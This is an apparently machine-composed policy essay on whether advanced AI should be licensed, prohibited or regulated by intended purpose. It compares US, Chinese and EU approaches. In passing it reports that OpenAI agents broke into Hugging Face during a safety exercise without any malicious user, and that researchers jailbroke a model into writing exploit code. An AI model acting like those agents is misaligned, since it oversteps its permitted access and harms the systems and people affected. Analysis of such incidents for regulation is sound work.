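Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. But he does not think voluntary action is enough, since one company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

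Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the plan's chances there. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such law, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

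### OpenAI's moving limit

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) pointed out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

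The proposal would work much like a license if somebody enforced the limits and raised them only on good evidence. In that case, Downes (2026) was too harsh in *People must remain in control of the future* to dismiss it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Without an enforcer, the limits would depend on competitors keeping their promises to each other.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large collection of documents. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, *L*, and perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts the next word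 about as well as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit accounts for better training methods as well as larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure and quoted a METR employee who thought it much better than compute alone.

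Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner, even though it scored 137 to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

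Companies could also easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would, especially once companies put all their effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

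Kaplan also wants to track the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thought that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures. These factors are closer to the dangers people want to prevent, but they are harder to measure than loss, so a regulator would have to rely more on judgement.

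### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. A license could keep out smaller competitors through its cost alone. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 50% to a $40 million one.

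David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei acknowledged such accusations in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His plan to limit the whole industry's speed gives critics a further argument, because it would make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he published the outline, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much, though share prices move for many reasons.

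However, Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training and would place outsiders in its offices, which is a lot to accept just for protection from competitors. A high threshold would also exempt most small firms, though one low enough to cover efficient models like Claude would exempt fewer. Congress could charge fees that rise with revenue, require officials to publish their reasons, and revive the conflict-of-interest rules from the 2023 framework. The regulator would still depend on a few companies for expertise. Capture is a real danger, but because these measures could reduce it, it is a stronger objection to a badly designed license than to licensing in general.

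### Open models and weak tests

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing would concentrate the most powerful models in a few hands, which could be more dangerous than letting many people study and use them. He wanted laws to regulate harmful uses instead.

The wording of S. 2938 supports part of his complaint, because it counts anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer. A small firm that adapted a large downloadable model might therefore have to join the testing programme. Congress could fix this by placing the duty on whoever first trained the model. Releasing the model is a harder problem, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. A regulator can let Larkfield sell access and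 withdraw the license later, but would have to be much surer before letting it publish the weights.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends largely on who uses it, for what, and with which protections around it. A model that can write a polite business email can also write a fraudulent one, and the text alone may not reveal the fraud. On this view, a regulator cannot certify a model as safe by testing it in isolation.

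Their argument is strongest for misuse. It is weaker for agents that act on their own, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user. A regulator could reasonably refuse a license after a failed test while treating a pass as only weak evidence of safety. But then no applicant could earn a license through tests alone. Approval would also have to depend on restricting what the model can access and monitoring how it behaves in use.

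## Where is government approval already required in practice?

No major AI power requires a license to train an advanced model. China comes closest, because a chatbot must pass an official assessment before a company can offer it to the public. American law requires no approval, but in June 2026 the federal government forced one company to switch off two models and persuaded another to delay a launch. The European Union and several American states ask developers for information rather than requiring approval.

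### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any general chatbot. The rules exempt research, internal use and services offered only abroad, so a company can train a model of any size and use it in its own laboratory without filing anything.

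The company first tests the service against a technical standard, or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own tests and passes the application to Beijing. A company that builds an app on a model that another firm has filed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

The standard that officials issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. A national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025. If Larkfield opened in Shanghai, it would have to ask its chatbot at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The chatbot would also have to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern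 China's political system and history, so Larkfield could not pass by making the chatbot refuse all political questions. Its staff would also have to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.

A chatbot could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but would be far too high for attempts to break out of a laboratory. The tests mostly concern the content of answers, and a model's ability to hack or automate AI research has little effect on the result.

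Chinese companies had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by early 2026. The procedure is legally a filing, not a license, but companies treat it as approval because the regulator can withhold a filing number and order an unfiled service to suspend operations. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes it as a registration process that officials turned into licensing, and warns that the US government could do the same.

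### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed. If it is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials and the developer choose together.

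The order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, so the public might wait longer, although several summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue if officials took 60 days. Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking might not be covered.

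### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either product, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both products for everyone.

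The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its own small, older Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

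On June 26 officials let some American organisations use Mythos again. They lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both products the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

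The letter formally imposed a license requirement. Export law lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

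OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's were offline. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. It complied because it thought doing so was the best route to a wider release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

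*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A delay of two or three weeks is short compared with the American lead of about six months, though companies may find it harder to plan around a delay of unknown length. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders while complying with China's own approval system, which suggests that requiring approval before release need not ruin an industry. But China's rules don't cover training or laboratory use, so they provide little evidence of how a stricter license would affect developers.

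### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that government approval is already required in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument more fully. Conner accepts that no single step created a license. But officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, and the shutdown of Fable showed every other company what might happen if it refused a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

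According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the order only standardises what companies already did. OpenAI, for instance, had a programme that gave trusted security teams early access to its models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but builds the official tests a mandatory system would need.

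Conner's opponents are right under a strict definition of licensing. Larkfield would break no federal law by releasing a new model without notifying the federal government. The government acted against Fable after its release, which is closer to a product recall. The export letter did require a license, but only for two products and for less than three weeks.

However, Conner is right about the incentives. A company that expects to be shut down if it ignores officials has good reason to wait for their consent, even if the law doesn't require it. Legal experts writing for Just Security expected courts to block any mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. An informal request is harder to challenge because there is no order for a judge to overturn.

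The public evidence for Conner's view comes mainly from two companies in June and July. The review of GPT-6 Astra in September was also officially voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could have gone ahead if officials had objected. Even if Conner is right, the system controls only who gets a finished model. It would not stop a company from training a more powerful model or, apart from the temporary ban on Anthropic's foreign staff, from using one internally. It therefore does little about the danger that most worries supporters of a ban on developing superintelligence.

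### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" in Trump's broad sense. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

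The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

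*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) pointed out that a company that misses a deadline under the accord faces no penalty. The auditors will also depend on the companies they audit for their fees. The accord could still make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody had warned them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

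### Laws that demand information

Three American states and the European Union have binding rules for developers of advanced models, but none makes a developer wait for approval.

| Law | What triggers it | What developers owe | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
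| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | A large frontier developer | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Any general-purpose model; stricter duties normally begin above 10^25 operations | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the largest models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Not in advance, but the European Commission can later have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

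The deadlines for incident reports start only when a company knows about the incident, so a 72-hour rule would not have helped OpenAI discover the Hugging Face break-in sooner. The Illinois audits might help companies discover such incidents sooner, if auditors check how well a company monitors its own agents. The White House accord would bring auditors into the six companies earlier than Illinois would, but no law would require those audits.

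The EU comes closer to supervising training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations, which may be well before training ends. The Commission could not enforce its rules for these models until August 2, 2026, so it had to negotiate with Anthropic to examine the first version of Mythos. It confirmed an agreement on June 1, almost two months after the model's April launch, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

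The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI and to seek a single federal policy that would override their rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). As a compromise, OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the main state rules into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "reverse federalism".

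### Speed and secrecy

The Commerce Department cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to Fable in one evening. Restoring public access took 19 days, partly because there was no agreed way to judge the seriousness of a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. If the scale had existed in June, the government could have told Anthropic what level it considered unacceptable, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

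The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. Only participating companies can read it, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Conner's Lawfare article lists basic questions that the secrecy leaves unanswered, such as which models the framework covers and whether a company may still share a model with foreign governments. Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions, some of which might help an attacker, but those reasons don't apply to deadlines, the grounds for a refusal or the name of the official who decides. China publishes its pass marks and a list of approved services, so its system is more open than the American one on these points.

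### Political discretion and appeal

The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply chain risk. Just Security noted that some observers therefore suspected the June letter was a punishment. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this, because it shows that officials were also worried about a competitor's model. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and sent Anthropic an order after its launch. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was fair.

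Foreign governments weren't entitled to an explanation either. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption and Trump refused, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Conner imagines worse uses of the same power, such as giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. China openly makes approval depend on the political content of a model's answers, and the James Madison Institute fears that American officials could do the same.

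Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued the government on June 23 and asked the court to suspend the ban immediately (complaint summarised in MLex, 2026). It had a serious case. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain" for two main reasons. First, the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere, but it relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China. Second, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself, and Fable's users see its answers, not its code or weights.

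The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies use such answers to train copies of American models. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the export rules do not treat giving someone an ordinary compiled program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual requirement to warn license holders before they lose a license. A future challenger would therefore have to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably.

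Anthropic objected to the use of the power without a fair and transparent legal process, not to the power itself. Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to let itself overrule the decision. After the Fable ban, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, also called on Congress to legislate. Any such law would need a deadline for the court as well as a right to a hearing, because an ordinary lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than the 19 days Fable was offline.

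## Could AI be regulated by its intended purpose instead?

The proposed bans, the EU's compute threshold and the order against Fable target a model based on what it can do or how much computation was used to train it. Approval by intended purpose instead requires the provider to show that a product is safe and works for a declared use, by particular people in particular conditions.

Such a law would keep some general systems off the market even if it didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, because nobody can supply evidence that a chatbot is safe for every task. Officials would not have to decide whether the chatbot matches or exceeds human performance, the question that makes the American bill so hard to apply.

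Larkfield's discharge-letter tool would need a more specific purpose than "helping doctors". If the purpose were "drafting discharge letters in English for adult surgical patients, for a doctor to check before signing", a tester would know which patients to sample, what counts as an error and who should catch it. Larkfield's evidence would no longer apply if a hospital later sent the letters out unchecked.

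### From medical devices to the AI Act

Medical device law has regulated products by their intended purpose for decades. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice heard a case in which a company wanted a competitor's machine for recording electrical activity in the brain taken off the market because it had no medical certificate. The maker said the machine was not sold for medical use, and the court held that a product without a medical purpose is not a medical device. Two identical machines can therefore face different rules if their makers describe their purposes differently.

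Safety engineers also judge a system's safety in the setting where it will be used. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) says that industries such as nuclear power and defence have used safety cases for six decades to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid say that every safety case should describe where the system will operate and under what constraints.

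The EU AI Act took the idea from product safety law. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, which depended mostly on their use. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", while software that recommends songs is not, even if both use the same method. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and let people oversee it.

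This is weaker than government approval. Most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act check their own compliance. Independent assessors are used mainly for products that already need them, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems.

The EU's AI Act, the most prominent attempt to regulate AI by intended purpose, was still being negotiated when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) observes that intended purpose "sits awkwardly" with such products, which have no single aim. The Council and the European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act passed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by their risks but these models by their capabilities.

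The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

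Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it did not significantly change the design. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter less than it seems. Nobody can yet say how well the EU's approach works, because its main rules have not taken effect.

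### The case for well-scoped systems

The argument for systems with a defined task is older than the current bills. Its best-known version is in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher. They argue that engineers can evaluate a system with specific applications by standard methods, but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. Engineers can test a bridge for its normal loads and range of weather, but a system advertised as able to act in any environment has no normal conditions to test it in. The paper also traces the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, but the argument about testing does not depend on that history.

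*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) turns the idea into a method. It borrows a concept from self-driving cars called the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. For AI in general, the description would cover the application, the people involved, the data and software, and the groups most at risk. Assessors work through combinations of these, list the hazards and score each one by multiplying its probability by its severity. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 uses with a severity of 2 scores 0.002. One that occurs once in 100,000 uses with a severity of 400 scores 0.004, so it is more urgent despite being much rarer.

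Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model, and compares this with aviation, where officials certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. But the method requires probabilities. Khlaaf concedes that estimating them for AI is an unsolved problem because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, which is also a difficulty for narrow systems.

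Khlaaf also points out that a system can do what its maker intends and still cause harm. A program for breaking into power stations, for example, has a clear purpose and is easy to test. A regulator must therefore be able to reject a product's purpose, as well as check that the product achieves it.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the term "generality debt" for what happens when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Someone has to make those decisions eventually, and they take more work by then. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling many tasks to coping with unfamiliar data, and criticizes most papers for never defining the word. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate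 $100 billion in profits, a definition that engineers could not use to design a safety test.

None of these three works proposes a law. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to choose defined tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue a wider range of them and give more people a say in choosing them. Khlaaf offers a technique for developers and auditors, though a regulator could adopt it.

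The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, campaigns for legislation. *The AGI Mythology*, from the institute, describes AGI as a term that companies like OpenAI made central to their marketing. In April 2023 the institute, Gebru and others published a brief urging EU lawmakers to regulate general-purpose models throughout their development and not to let developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Some leading advocates of well-scoped systems evidently did not think that rules about particular uses were enough.

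One objection is that people already buy general tools, such as laptops and spreadsheets, without anyone's approval, even though these tools can be used for fraud. This comparison holds better for simple chatbots than for AI agents that choose their own steps. A spreadsheet does what its user tells it to, and someone can usually trace an error to a formula, whereas an agent is more like an employee.

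### A mammogram and a chatbot

Breast cancer screening provides an example of good evidence for a stated purpose. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

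Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

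These results support selling the software to help radiologists screen for breast cancer. They do not show that it could replace radiologists, and it might do worse with different scanners or a different population. A regulator could write each of these limits into the approval.

Now suppose Larkfield's general chatbot gives medical advice. A parent asks how much paracetamol a toddler can take, a man asks whether his chest pain can wait until Monday, and a woman describes a lump but forgets to mention her family history. Researchers would have to decide what counts as good advice in each case, and whether to compare it with a doctor's advice, a search engine's results or no advice at all. If Larkfield ran a trial as large as the Swedish one for each of 200 common complaints, it would need 21 million people. Many of the trials could be smaller, but time would still be a problem. The first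 women joined the Swedish trial in 2021, and a chatbot trial that began then would have tested a model older than ChatGPT.

Defenders of general systems can answer that governments license doctors without testing them on every disease. They test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, require supervised practice and punish negligence. Perhaps a chatbot could earn a general medical license the same way, and refusing it one would hurt people who cannot see a doctor.

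This is a serious argument, but exams are a better guide to people's abilities than to AI's. A doctor who can explain a rare heart condition will almost certainly recognise a common one. AI abilities are less even, as GPT-5's lopsided scores showed. A fault in a chatbot can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a bad doctor harms only their own patients. Larkfield could choose a purpose broader than reading mammograms but narrower than doing everything a doctor does, such as telling adults whether a symptom needs attention today. Researchers could then compare the AI's advice with that of nurses on a telephone helpline.

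### Disclaimers

Larkfield might try to avoid this by printing "not medical advice" under every answer. The brain recorder case shows why a company would be tempted to.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it. Larkfield could not forbid hiring decisions in its terms while its website showed a manager ranking CVs. But a company that clearly excluded hiring in all its material could probably still avoid the duties, even if it suspected that some customers would ignore the exclusion. The guidelines are also not binding,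 and the final version was not expected until the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

The amended Act gives companies another reason to disclaim high-risk uses. When someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help by supplying technical documents, information about known faults and access for testing. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* exempts a provider that has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The same statement can therefore spare Larkfield both the high-risk duties and the work of helping others meet them.

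A new EU ban on sexual deepfakes offers a better model. Since December 2, 2026, a company may not sell an AI system whose intended purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A disclaimer alone would not protect the provider.

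Lawmakers could write a similar rule about hacking. It would be milder than the American bill, because a chatbot that could hack would stay legal if its safeguards reliably stopped customers from using it to do so. The deepfake law expressly leaves developers free to build the technical abilities themselves. That suits image generators, but it would not satisfy people who fear what a model might do inside a laboratory.

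### Users who change the purpose

Customers can also change a system's purpose after they buy it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant Copilot, but a customer's employee does so anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, called this a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

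The wording leaves some doubt about this. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes, and an employee who pastes a CV into Copilot does not change Microsoft's documents. A court might require something more deliberate, such as a company policy of screening applicants this way. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

It is fair to hold people responsible for a risk they created, but they may be unable to do what the law then requires. If a 30-person estate agency used Larkfield's chatbot to rank job applicants, it could not document how Larkfield had trained the model, and Larkfield might have no duty to tell it. The agency would probably stop, or continue without telling regulators. Regulators would struggle to find out, because a CV looks like any other text that people give to a chatbot.

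Larkfield is in a better position to notice forbidden uses, so a law could require providers to watch for the common kinds and block them. Customers would lose some privacy as a result. Agents make the problem worse, since the same agent might both book flights and screen applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern.

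### One model behind thousands of products

Suppose 2,000 companies build products on Larkfield's model, and each product has its own approved purpose. If Larkfield updates the model every two months, each company must check six times a year that its evidence still holds, for a total of 12,000 checks. Much of that work would be duplicated, and all of the companies might miss a fault that appears only outside their own narrow tests.

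They could divide the work instead. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit to allocate duties among a model's developers, the companies that adapt it, those that build it into products and those that use the products. Under this approach, Larkfield would test its model for general faults, the maker of a discharge-letter tool would test the tool on real cases, and the hospital would make sure that doctors read the letters.

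The AI Act relies partly on contracts between companies. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. But a start-up with ten employees has little power to make a large laboratory reveal anything, and the standard terms that the EU's AI Office may publish would be voluntary.

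Larkfield's tests for general faults would not depend on any one product's purpose. A law requiring them would regulate the model itself, as the EU already does through its separate duties for general-purpose models. Regulation by purpose can work well for a mammogram reader or a hiring tool, but it needs a second set of rules for the model that such products share.

### Danger before there is a product

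People who fear superintelligence have a more basic objection, that a dangerous system might never become a product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise, and no customer was using them.

The AI Act covers some internal use. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, a company also puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. But AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Larkfield's 200 research agents would not face the high-risk duties if the company moved them from Leeds to Dublin. The Commission can add uses only within the areas already on the list, such as employment and policing, so covering AI research would require new legislation. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 100* reproduces, also excludes models that a company uses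 for research or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

Lawmakers could require developers to declare a purpose before training begins. A laboratory could honestly give a scientific purpose, such as "to find out what a larger model can do," but it could not prove beforehand that the experiment was safe. Rather than rely on the stated purpose, the regulator would have to judge the model's likely abilities and the laboratory's precautions, as it would under a license.

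Supporters could reply that regulating products would reduce the danger indirectly, by changing what is profitable. Companies spend billions on general models because they expect to sell them for almost every use. If they had to provide separate evidence for each use, revenue would arrive more slowly, and investors might prefer cheaper, specialised systems. That is plausible, but Larkfield could still train one very capable model and sell it through 50 approved products. The financial pressure also would not affect an organisation, such as an army, that wanted such a model only for its own use, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

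## Is prohibition or licensing the better strategy?

Governments that regulate AI products by purpose must still decide how to regulate the underlying models. They can prohibit the most capable systems or have officials approve them one at a time. The two approaches differ most in what happens when officials approve a system they should have refused and in what developers do when they cannot get permission.

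### The case for prohibition

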